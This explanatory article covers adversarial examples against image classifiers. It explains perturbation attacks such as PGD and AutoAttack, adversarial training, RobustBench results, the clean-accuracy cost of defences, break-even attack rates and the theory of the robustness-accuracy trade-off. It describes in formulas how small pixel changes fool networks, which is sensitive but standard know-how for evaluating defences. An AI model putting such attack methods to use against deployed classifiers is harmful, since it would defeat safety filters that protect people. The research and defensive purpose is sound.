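# What it costs to defend neural networks against adversarial examples: lost accuracy, regressions and displaced weaknesses

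## What adversarial examples are, and what it means to patch a trained network

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, to make a neural network get it wrong. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with up to billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, the network processes labelled data, and an algorithm shifts each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, a score of how wrong the network's answers are. A trained network can classify new photographs very accurately and still fail on a picture that a person can't tell apart from one it got right. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the name "adversarial examples" and reported that an image altered to fool one network often fools others, even networks trained on different data.

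The usual illustration is a photograph of a panda from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled it "panda" with 57.7% confidence. For every pixel value, the researchers computed whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, then moved it in that direction by 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record. GoogLeNet labelled the new picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, though a person sees no change. The researchers' explanation is that tiny changes add up. If part of a network computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, and the weights have average magnitude $m$, then moving every input by $\varepsilon$ in the worst direction shifts the sum by $\varepsilon m n$, and a photograph has many thousands of inputs. Random noise of the same size does far less harm because its positive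 and negative effects on the sum mostly cancel.

Photographs are the most convenient case, but adversarial examples can also be sounds or physical objects. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the reporting of software flaws, gave examples in a vulnerability note of March 2020. They included audio clips that make a speech recogniser produce any text the attacker likes, eyeglass frames that defeat face recognition, and a 2019 demonstration in which stickers on a closed road made a Tesla on Autopilot change lanes. The problem has outlasted those systems. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) studies it in convolutional networks, the family of image classifiers to which GoogLeNet belonged.

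### Threat models, budgets and two kinds of accuracy

Any classifier fails if the attacker can change the image without limit, so a claim of robustness needs a threat model, which states what changes the attacker may make and what the attacker knows. In a white-box setting, the attacker knows everything about the network, including its weights. In a black-box setting, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs, or build the attack on a different network and hope it also works on the target.

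Researchers mostly measure the size of a change with one of two norms. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The $\ell_2$ norm is the straight-line distance between the two images, or the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation budget, written $\varepsilon$, is the largest change the threat model allows. Croce and Hein (2020) formally define an adversarial example in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. For an image $x$ that the network correctly puts in class $c$, an altered image $z$ is an adversarial example if it is still a valid image, its distance from $x$ is at most $\varepsilon$, and the network's highest-scoring class for $z$ is no longer $c$.

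Most of the numbers in this field come from two image collections. CIFAR-10 contains small colour pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet has about 1.28 million larger training photographs in a thousand classes. The usual budgets for CIFAR-10 are 8/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm (pixel values run from 0 to 255, and each may change by up to 8) and 0.5 in the $\ell_2$ norm, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. For ImageNet the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget is 4/255. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so changing all of them by 8/255, as the $\ell_\infty$ budget allows, produces an $\ell_2$ distance of about 1.7, more than three times the $\ell_2$ budget.

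Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack within a stated budget. The ideal measure would count the inputs on which no allowed change causes an error, but computing it exactly is intractable for networks of useful size, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench*. Testers therefore run an attack and count the inputs the network still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound on the true figure, because a stronger attack may find errors that a weaker one missed. Certified methods instead prove a lower bound, which is often far below the network's real robustness.

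### Adversarial training

The best-tested defence puts adversarial examples into the training itself. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this in 2014 on handwritten digits, using the same one-step alteration as for the panda, and cut the error rate on such inputs from 89.4% to 17.9%. The form that became standard comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who wrote the defender's goal as a min-max problem:

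$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an image drawn from the data $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ its correct label, $\delta$ an alteration from the allowed set $S$, and $L$ the loss of a network with weights $\theta$. The inner maximum is the attacker's task of finding the allowed alteration that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the defender's task of choosing weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average. Ordinary training solves the same problem with $\delta$ fixed at zero. In the rest of this discussion, an undefended model is one trained this way.

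Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which changing each pixel value raises the loss. The method keeps only the gradient's sign, moves every value by the step size $\alpha$ in that direction, and then applies the projection $\Pi$, which returns any value outside the budget to the nearest edge. (It is called descent because it descends on the negative of the loss.) The CIFAR-10 experiments used a budget of 8 and seven steps of size 2. For example, if a pixel value is 120, the attack can change it to anything from 112 to 128. If it starts at random at 117 and the gradient is positive at every step, the value rises through 119, 121,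 123, 125 and 127. The sixth step would take it to 129 and the seventh to 130, but the projection returns it to 128 each time.

In each pass of the training loop, the algorithm draws a batch of labelled images, gives each a random starting alteration within the budget, and runs the seven PGD steps against the current network. It then makes one ordinary weight update on the altered images, keeping their original labels. For the next batch, it computes a new attack against the updated weights. The justification for updating at the worst point found is Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation. Real networks do not quite meet its conditions, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily in the experiments. Repeating the attack steps also matters, because with a large budget, networks trained only on the one-step attack learned to handle that attack but had no robustness against PGD.

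In the 2017 CIFAR-10 experiments, a network of this design reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. The adversarially trained network's robust accuracy fell as the attacker made more effort, from 56.1% under the one-step attack to 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the most robust CIFAR-10 model on the main public leaderboard had 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy under a tougher test. That model still misclassified about one picture in four under attack, including some it would have got wrong anyway.

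### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound, so a weak attack can make a defence look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein traced many inflated results to two faults in how PGD is commonly used: a fixed step size, and a loss whose gradient vanishes when the network is very confident. In one published defence the gradient was zero almost everywhere, so PGD achieved little. Dividing the network's output scores by a constant, which doesn't change its decisions, was enough to give a lower and much more accurate figure. To fix these faults, Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in turn and has no settings to tune. Two are improved versions of PGD, one searches for the smallest alteration that causes an error, and the last is a black-box attack that needs no gradients. An input counts towards robust accuracy only if all four fail. On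 more than 50 published models, AutoAttack gave a lower figure than the original paper in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. Croce and Hein offered it as the minimum test for a new defence, not as the strongest possible attack.

RobustBench is the leaderboard that grew out of it. Its maintainers run AutoAttack on submitted models at the fixed budgets given above, and Bunzel counted 186 adversarially trained models on its four tracks. They exclude networks with zero gradients, networks with random components and networks that solve an optimisation problem for every input, because such features often block standard attacks without making the network much more robust. They also invite adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence, and list the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found. One objection is that the test is unrealistic. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack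 a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that simple detectors catch AutoAttack's alterations at 8/255 almost every time. That is a fair point about AutoAttack, which does not try to evade detectors, but the result may not hold against an attacker who knows about the detector.

Two common defences can leave the classifier's weights unchanged. Detectors flag suspicious inputs before or alongside classification. Input preprocessing transforms or cleans each input before the network receives it, but CERT/CC warned in 2020 that this does not work against an attacker who knows about it.

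### Patching a program and patching a network

All of these measures are patches in the broad sense of changes to a trained network or its surroundings meant to stop a known failure. The word comes from software, so people may expect these patches to work like software patches. *Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022), a policy brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, describes how traditional software is patched. A vulnerability usually starts as a programming mistake, and once it is found, a programmer can often correct it with a simple change in one place. For example, if a program forgets to check the length of a file name, a programmer can add the check without changing unrelated code, such as the code that prints invoices.

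A trained network has no line of code that deals with pandas, and the weights that turned the altered panda into a gibbon also process every other picture. Changing them to correct one answer can change any of the others, and adversarial training changes weights throughout the network. CERT/CC therefore classed adversarial examples as a vulnerability in the algorithm and notified no vendor, because the flaw was not specific to any product. It knew of no specific practical solution, and advised that adversarial training makes attacks much harder but does not guarantee protection.

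Lohn and Hoffman give four reasons why a vendor may leave a machine-learning system unrepaired: a complete fix may not exist, retraining may cost too much, the fix may reduce performance too much, or securing the system against one type of attack may expose it to another. On cost, they cite OpenAI, which found a bug affecting its now-superseded language model GPT-3 but decided against retraining, which would have cost an estimated $4.6 million. To illustrate the fourth reason, they imagine a defence that stops attackers from hiding a tank in an image but makes it easier to trigger false detections of tanks. They call the evidence on this early, but in some later experiments, defending against one type of attack did increase vulnerability to another. They conclude that, for people managing vulnerabilities, ignoring a patch is sometimes the best security decision.

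Their main example of a partial fix with large drawbacks is the winning entry in a competition for defences. They write that its accuracy fell from 79 to 62 percent, that it needed additional training on over a billion images, and that attacks still succeeded more than half the time. The source, *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018), gives somewhat different details. The fall from 78.91% to 62.32% was in a comparison network that had only adversarial training. Xie and colleagues' own design added blocks that filter noise out of the network's intermediate results, and its accuracy fell from 79.08% to 65.30%. The competition entry was a third, larger network built on the same idea. It classified 50.6% of the contest images correctly against all 48 attackers, so it failed on slightly under half. In white-box tests with 100 steps of PGD, it failed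 on about 60%.

The failure rates also need careful reading, because they include pictures that the network would have misclassified anyway. The denoising network was 65.30% accurate on clean images and 42.6% accurate under a 2,000-step attack, so the attack spoiled roughly a third of the answers that would otherwise have been right. The test also allowed large changes to the images, up to 16 on the 256-level pixel scale, which is about four times the RobustBench limit for ImageNet. For models tested under that RobustBench limit, Bunzel puts the average loss of clean accuracy at 8.5 percentage points, compared with undefended models of the same or the closest standard design. During training, Xie and colleagues ran 30 attack steps before every weight update, which multiplied the computation about thirtyfold. Training even the comparison network took some 52 hours on 128 graphics processors.

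The example therefore supports Lohn and Hoffman's point, though the numbers are smaller for the better design. It weakly supports their broader claim that fixes across a range of machine-learning applications modestly improve security but greatly reduce performance, because the endnote to that claim cites only this one paper on image classifiers.

A year later a larger group reached similar conclusions. In *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) summarised a workshop that CSET and the Stanford Cyber Policy Center had held in July 2022. They write that developers may be unable to patch a model, or may have to retrain it at considerable expense, and that the retrained model may do worse on inputs that nobody has tampered with. An attack or a fix that works on one version of a model may also fail on another, a problem that ordinary software seldom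 has. A vulnerability may be short-lived if an organisation keeps retraining its model on new data, and may exist in only some copies if the organisation fine-tunes a central model separately for many devices. They expected organisations to put mitigation ahead of repair, and often to keep running systems with known weaknesses. They also wrote that the size of the trade-off between security and performance is hard to assess, and knew of no established process for weighing it.

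The two CSET publications are not independent sources, since Lohn helped to organise the workshop, and both offer expert judgement more than measurement. But their claims are specific enough to test on individual networks. A defender who has changed a network, or is about to, needs to find out how much the change reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs, what it breaks, and whether it removes the weakness or moves it to an attack that nobody has tried yet.

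## Measuring how much clean accuracy a defence costs

Papers on defences usually report the defended model's clean accuracy and robust accuracy. Neither figure shows how much accuracy the defence lost, because that depends on what an undefended model would have scored on the same task. In Bunzel's example, a defended classifier that gets 84% of ordinary pictures right may have lost two points or ten. Bunzel argues that a company might accept a two-point loss as an insurance premium against attacks, while a ten-point loss could make the model unusable. Researchers seldom give the undefended figure. Bunzel sees no malice in this, since they write for specialists who compare each new defended model with earlier defended ones, and they often use network designs that don't lead the ordinary rankings.

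Bunzel therefore took all 186 defended models on RobustBench and calculated the accuracy gap of each:

$$\Delta_{\text{clean}} = a_m - r$$

Here $a_m$ is the clean accuracy of the defended model and $r$ is the clean accuracy of an undefended baseline. A gap of −6 means the defended model gets six fewer ordinary pictures right in every hundred. The gap depends heavily on which undefended model is used as the baseline.

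### Choosing the baseline

The best undefended model available is the natural baseline for someone who would otherwise deploy it. Bunzel took the accuracies of the best undefended models from Papers with Code, a site that ranks published models. They are 99.50% on CIFAR-10, 91.00% on ImageNet and 96.08% on CIFAR-100, which has small pictures like those in CIFAR-10 but a hundred classes. However, the record holders often have better designs than the defended networks or had more training data, and part of the gap in accuracy is then unrelated to the defence.

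Comparing each defended model with the best undefended model of its own year is fairer than comparing it with a later one, since nobody could have used a 2022 classifier in 2019. But it makes almost no difference, because the CIFAR-10 record was already 99.37% in 2019 and has barely risen since.

The median undefended model is supposed to represent a typical alternative, but it depends on which models people submitted. Accuracy on the ImageNet list runs from 38.1% to 91.0%, and the lowest entries come from systems that learned each class from one or a few examples, which no one would consider when choosing a production classifier.

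The best baseline for measuring the defence's own effect is an undefended network of the same architecture. Bunzel looked up the published accuracy for each architecture and, where there was none, used a related architecture with a known accuracy as a proxy. The table gives the mean accuracy gaps in percentage points.

| Track | Defended models | Best | Same year | Median | Same architecture, proxies included | Same architecture, exact matches only |
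|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 98 | −12.01 | −11.92 | −11.41 | −7.59 | −7.92 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 20 | −7.71 | −7.70 | −7.11 | −3.50 | −4.04 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 38 | −29.47 | −29.40 | −24.34 | −17.47 | −13.96 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 30 | −17.88 | −17.76 | −9.48 | −8.52 | −8.52 (30 models) |

The mean loss in clean accuracy is between 7.7 and 29.5 points against the best undefended model, and between 4.0 and 14.0 points against an undefended model with exactly the same architecture. On ImageNet, matching the architecture reduces the apparent loss by more than half.

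These averages cover every model on the leaderboard, including defences that no one would now choose. On the main CIFAR-10 track, four of the 98 models have a robust accuracy below 2%, so they lost clean accuracy and gained almost no robustness. The largest gap on that track, 54.77 points, is for a small network designed to have provable guarantees at the expense of clean accuracy, which is 44.73%. The ten most robust models on each track better indicate how much clean accuracy a defender would lose today. On average, they are less accurate than the best undefended model by 5.85 points on CIFAR-10 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, 5.70 in the $\ell_2$ norm, 21.21 on CIFAR-100 and 13.06 on ImageNet.

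The loss of clean accuracy has also shrunk over time, at least on ImageNet. Defended ImageNet models published in 2019 averaged 62.56% clean accuracy, 25 points below that year's best undefended model. Those published in 2024 averaged 77.35%, less than 14 points below. On CIFAR-10 the same gap narrowed from about 12 points in 2019 to about 8 in 2024, though it was smaller still in one of the years between.

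### How far to trust the architecture matches

Bunzel found an architectural baseline for 184 models, but for 94 of them it is only a proxy. Using proxies makes little difference on the two CIFAR-10 tracks, where the exact matches give slightly larger accuracy gaps than the full set. It matters a great deal on CIFAR-100, where the proxy figures look wrong.

The clearest sign is the CIFAR-100 track's top model, for which Bunzel reports 75.13% clean accuracy and a gap of 20.21 points to its proxy. The proxy, a WideResNet-40-8, must then have scored 95.34%, which is the figure Bunzel gives for it on CIFAR-10, a much easier task. An undefended WideResNet-28-10, from the same family of convolutional networks named by depth and width, reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100. The track's largest architectural gap, 34.48 points, is consistent with the same mistake, since 95.34 minus 34.48 is 60.86, the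 clean accuracy of another CIFAR-100 entry with the same proxy. The mean of 17.47 points is therefore almost certainly too large. The exact-match mean of 13.96 points is the better estimate, although it is based on ten models.

Even when the defended and undefended networks have the same architecture, the measured loss depends on how the undefended one was trained. For an undefended WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, Bunzel uses 96.0% accuracy, from the original architecture paper, while RobustBench lists its own ordinarily trained copy at 94.78%. One defended WideResNet-28-10 on the leaderboard has 92.16% clean accuracy, a loss of 3.84 points against Bunzel's baseline and 2.62 against RobustBench's. Against the best undefended model of any design, the gap is 7.34 points. For ImageNet networks, Bunzel chose the original published weights over newer ones from an improved recipe, which probably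 makes the gaps smaller than a defender starting today would find.

Training data causes a similar problem. The leading CIFAR-10 model learned from 300 million synthetic pictures, while the standard training set has 50,000. An ordinary network of the same design might also do better with those extra pictures, in which case the defence loses more accuracy than the comparison shows. Bunzel tries to separate out models that used extra data, but this does not settle the question because it relies on a flag in the Papers with Code lists. On ImageNet, the best score is 91.00% with or without the flagged models. Bunzel attributes that score to CoCa, which learned from huge collections of captioned images, so the flag seems to have missed it.

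A defender can avoid most of these difficulties by training the same network twice on the same data, with and without the defence, and testing both on the inputs the system will receive. Bunzel recommends a similar comparison as future work. Nobody has yet done this for the large networks at the top of the leaderboard, so we don't know exactly how much clean accuracy they lose to their defences.

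### The most robust models on each track

On all four tracks, the model with the highest AutoAttack score uses MeanSparse, a filter added to a network after adversarial training, and Bunzel reports these models as the leaders. But MeanSparse loses its lead under the stronger attacks that RobustBench also includes in its "best known" robust accuracy.

| Track | MeanSparse: clean accuracy | MeanSparse: AutoAttack | MeanSparse: best known | Leader by best known figure | Leader: clean accuracy | Leader: robust accuracy |
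|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | 95.51% | 87.28% | 84.33% | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ | 75.13% | 44.78% | 42.25% | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ | 78.80% | 62.12% | 58.92% | Swin-L | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The lower figures on both $\ell_\infty$ CIFAR tracks come from AutoAttack's own versions of PGD, adapted to use a smoother approximation of the part of the network that blocks useful gradients when computing the gradient. According to RobustBench, the MeanSparse entry for CIFAR-100 is the leading WideResNet-70-16 with the filter added. The filter seemed to raise that network's robust accuracy by about two points, but under the adapted attack the filtered network scores slightly below the original. Croce and colleagues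 give the corrected $\ell_2$ and ImageNet figures in the model list published with the RobustBench code.

Small differences at the top of the leaderboard mean little. The standard ImageNet test uses 5,000 pictures, so the leader's 59.68% and the next model's 59.56% differ by six pictures. Shortcuts in testing have larger effects. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) tested CIFAR models on a fixed quarter of the test pictures to save computation, and its scores were about half a point higher than the leaderboard's.

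The leading CIFAR-10 network comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained many networks of different sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and fitted curves to the results to predict what larger training runs would achieve. The curves flatten out at about 90% robust accuracy. Reaching human performance this way would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best graphics processors of the time. Human volunteers in a small test also scored around 90% on the altered pictures, because in roughly one case in ten the attack had changed the picture so much that its original label no longer fitted. If that estimate is right, the network's robust accuracy of 73.71% should be compared with a ceiling of about 90%.

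No newer model has overtaken these on the leaderboard, whose latest entries date from 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks the network of Bartoldson and colleagues first on CIFAR-10 and the same WideResNet-70-16 from 2023 first on CIFAR-100. The leaderboard is incomplete, however. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) worked on extending adversarial training to much larger scales, but none of its models is among the ten highest ImageNet entries. The ImageNet figures above are therefore the best on RobustBench, but may not be the best published.

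### The break-even share of attacks

Bunzel reports clean and robust accuracy side by side rather than combining them, because any single score would hide part of the trade-off. A defender still has to decide whether the gain in robust accuracy justifies the loss of clean accuracy, and that depends on how often attacks occur. A short calculation shows how frequent attacks must be for the defended and undefended models to perform equally well.

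Let $q$ be the share of inputs that an attacker has altered. Let $A$ be the clean accuracy of the undefended model, $D$ the clean accuracy that the defence costs, and $R$ the robust accuracy it gains. Suppose that the undefended model gets every attacked input wrong, as RobustBench's undefended CIFAR-10 network does under AutoAttack. The undefended model's overall accuracy is then $(1-q)A$, and the defended model's is $(1-q)(A-D)+qR$. Setting the two equal removes $A$ and leaves

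$$(1-q)D = qR, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q=\frac{D}{D+R}$$

The left side of the first equation is what the defence loses on ordinary inputs, and the right side is what it gains on attacked ones. Above the break-even $q$, the defended model makes fewer mistakes in total than the undefended one.

For CIFAR-10 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the leading defended model has 93.68% clean accuracy against 99.50% for the best undefended one, so $D$ is 5.82 and $R$ is 73.71. The break-even share is 5.82 divided by 79.53, or about 7.3%. For ImageNet, $D$ is 12.38 and $R$ is 59.68, which gives about 17.2%. (Bunzel's figures for MeanSparse, without the correction for stronger attacks, would give 7.3% and 16.4%.)

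Suppose a system classifies 10,000 pictures and an attacker has altered 1% of them. At the CIFAR-10 accuracies, the undefended model gets about 9,850 right and the defended one about 9,350, so the defence causes about 500 more errors. If the attacker has altered 20%, the undefended model gets 7,960 right and the defended one about 8,970.

The break-even share is much more sensitive to $D$ than to $R$. On CIFAR-10, losing another point of clean accuracy would raise it from 7.3% to 8.5%, while losing a point of robust accuracy would raise it only to 7.4%. The choice of baseline therefore matters a lot. The defended WideResNet-28-10, with 92.16% clean accuracy and 67.73% robust accuracy, breaks even at 9.8% against the best undefended model, 5.4% against the original paper's figure for its own architecture, and 3.7% against RobustBench's copy.

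For the same reason, the most robust model is not always the best choice. On CIFAR-100, the leading model breaks even with the best undefended one when about 33% of inputs are under attack. The third-placed entry, MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, breaks even at about 24%. It has 83.08% clean accuracy and 41.80% robust accuracy. The leader makes fewer errors than MixedNUTS only if more than 90% of inputs are under attack. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding figure is about 27%.

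The formula assumes a strong attacker. Against an attacker who cannot see the network's weights, an undefended model may get a share $U$ of attacked inputs right, which reduces the gain to $R-U$. If $U$ were 40% and the defended model still scored 73.71%, the CIFAR-10 break-even share would double to about 15%. An attacker who exceeds the perturbation budget or finds a better attack than those tested also reduces the gain and raises the break-even share.

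### When errors under attack cost more

So far every error has counted the same. In many systems it shouldn't. A photo library that files a dog under "cat" annoys its owner, while an attacker who gets a forbidden image past a filter has achieved something on purpose and may repeat it. If an error under attack costs $k$ times as much as an ordinary error, the gain on attacked inputs becomes $kqR$, and the break-even share is

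$$q=\frac{D}{D+kR}$$

The table applies this to the leading model on each track, with the best undefended model as the baseline.

| Track | $D$ | $R$ | $k=0.1$ | $k=1$ | $k=10$ | $k=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 5.82 | 73.71 | 44% | 7.3% | 0.78% | 0.08% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | 3.96 | 84.97 | 32% | 4.5% | 0.46% | 0.05% |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ | 20.86 | 42.66 | 83% | 32.8% | 4.7% | 0.49% |
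| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ | 12.38 | 59.68 | 67% | 17.2% | 2.0% | 0.21% |

When $k$ is large, the break-even share is close to $D/(kR)$, so making errors under attack ten times as harmful cuts it to roughly a tenth. With $k=100$, the ImageNet defence breaks even if about one input in 500 is an attack. If ordinary errors do more harm than errors under attack, $k$ may be below one, as in a medical classifier that few people have any reason to attack. At $k=0.1$, about two thirds of the inputs would have to be attacks for the same defence to break even.

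## Why defended networks lose accuracy, and whether the loss is unavoidable

The break-even share of attacks depends mostly on $D$, the clean accuracy that a model loses when it is defended. If $D$ could fall to zero, a defended model would make fewer errors however rare attacks were. Researchers disagree about whether it can. There may be no classifier that is both accurate and robust on the task. Or one may exist, but there may be too little training data to find it, or the training method may use the data poorly. The loss is unavoidable only if no such classifier exists, so it matters which of these explanations each argument below supports.

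### A task on which robustness must cost accuracy

The best-known argument that the conflict is inherent comes from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. They invented a task simple enough to analyse exactly. Each input has a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and $d+1$ features:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1)$$

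The feature $x_1$ matches the label with probability $p$, say 95%. Each of the other features is drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred a tiny distance $\eta$ from zero on the label's side. One of these weak features is almost useless for predicting the label, but the average of many is very accurate. With $d=10{,}000$ such features and $\eta=0.03$, the average is centred 0.03 on the correct side of zero with a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is wrong for about one in 740 inputs. A classifier that uses this average has about 99.9% clean accuracy, while one that uses only $x_1$ has 95%.

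An attacker who can change every feature by up to $2\eta$, or 0.06, cannot flip $x_1$, which is always $+1$ or $-1$. But the attacker can move the centre of every weak feature from 0.03 on the correct side to 0.03 on the wrong side, and the average then gives the wrong label about 99.9% of the time. The classifier that uses $x_1$ alone still has 95% accuracy.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that no cleverer combination of the features avoids the conflict. Any classifier with clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has robust accuracy of at most

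$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

The proof rests on two kinds of input that look the same. Take an input with label $+1$ whose reliable feature is correct, and let the attacker shift its weak features. The result has $x_1=+1$ and weak features typical of label $-1$. Statistically, it is identical to an unaltered input with label $-1$ whose reliable feature happens to be wrong. The classifier must treat the two alike, so whenever it would be right about one it would be wrong about the other. Let $u$ be its error rate on unaltered inputs whose reliable feature is correct, and $v$ its error rate on those whose reliable feature is wrong. Then

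$$\text{clean error}=pu+(1-p)v,\qquad \text{accuracy under this attack}=pv+(1-p)u$$

Since $p$ is at least one half, the second quantity is never more than $p/(1-p)$ times the first, which gives the bound.

With $p=0.95$ the factor is 19, so 99% clean accuracy caps robust accuracy at 19%. Out of 10,000 inputs, for example, the reliable feature is correct on 9,500 and wrong on 500. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can make up to 100 errors, and it does best against the attacker if all 100 fall among those 500 inputs, which makes $v$ 20%. Under attack it is then right on 20% of the 9,500, or 1,900 inputs, which is 19% of the total. The cap rises to 76% at 96% clean accuracy and to 95% at 95%, which the classifier using $x_1$ alone achieves. More training data would not raise these caps, because the bound applies even to a classifier built with complete knowledge of the task.

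Real pictures seem to contain weak features of this kind. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) split CIFAR-10 pictures into 3,072 principal components, which are directions of variation ordered from the largest to the smallest. Removing the 512 largest left only about 2% of the variation, yet an ordinary network trained on the rest still reached about 85% accuracy. A network trained on only the smallest 1,024 components, which hold 0.02% of the variation, reached 39%, when guessing would give 10%. An attacker who can make only small changes to a picture can still overwrite signals this faint, so a robust classifier cannot depend on them.

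The measurements of Tsipras and colleagues also fit the theory, since a larger budget should rule out more features. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 92.20% clean accuracy. Adversarial training gave 89.64% at a budget of 2/255, 86.54% at 4/255 and 79.57% at 8/255. Newer networks lose far less at 8/255, so much of the loss at that budget was due to the methods of the time.

### Errors near the decision boundary

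Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divide the errors of a classifier under attack into two parts:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}=\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}+\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$$

The natural error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}$ is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. The boundary error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share that it gets right but that lie close enough to its decision boundary for a perturbation within the budget to change its answer. The leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy, so its natural error is 6.32% and its measured boundary error is 19.97%. About three quarters of its errors under attack are on images that it classifies correctly when they are unaltered.

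The equation is true of every classifier and does not itself imply a conflict. For that, Zhang and colleagues give a small example. Divide the line from 0 to 1 into stripes as wide as the budget, and label them alternately $-1$ and $+1$. A classifier that follows the stripes has no natural error, but an attacker can push any point into the next stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers $+1$ is wrong half the time, but no attack changes its answers, so its robust error is only 50%. (Their training method, TRADES, lets the defender choose how much weight to give each kind of error.)

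In the stripe example, the attack pushes a point into the next stripe, where it belongs to the other class, but robust accuracy counts the classifier as wrong if it predicts that class. Similarly, in the task of Tsipras and colleagues, an attacked input is indistinguishable from a natural but less common member of the other class. Both examples therefore depend on classes that overlap once the attacker's changes are allowed. Whether robustness must reduce accuracy on photographs depends on whether classes of photographs overlap in this way.

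### Whether an accurate and robust classifier exists

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distances between pictures of different classes in four image datasets, using the $\ell_\infty$ norm with pixel values from 0 to 1. Hongyang Zhang, the first author of the TRADES paper, was also a co-author of this one.

| Collection | Closest pair of different classes, both in the training set | Closest pair of different classes, one test and one training picture | Usual budget |
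|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet (a few broad classes) | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |

With a few exceptions, pictures with different labels are more than twice the attacker's budget apart. The exceptions are three duplicate or very noisy pictures, which the SVHN training figure leaves out, and a few similar cases in Restricted ImageNet. In CIFAR-10, the two most similar training pictures with different labels differ by about 54 of the 255 brightness steps in at least one value, while the attacker may change each value by up to 8.

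Yang and colleagues then prove that a classifier can be both accurate and robust to changes smaller than $r$ whenever classes are at least $2r$ apart. Their classifier assigns each input to the class whose nearest member is closest. If an attacker moves an input by less than $r$, it is still less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other, so the classifier is still correct. They conclude that the trade-off is "not intrinsic" to image classification, and point out that the classes in Tsipras and colleagues' task are not separated.

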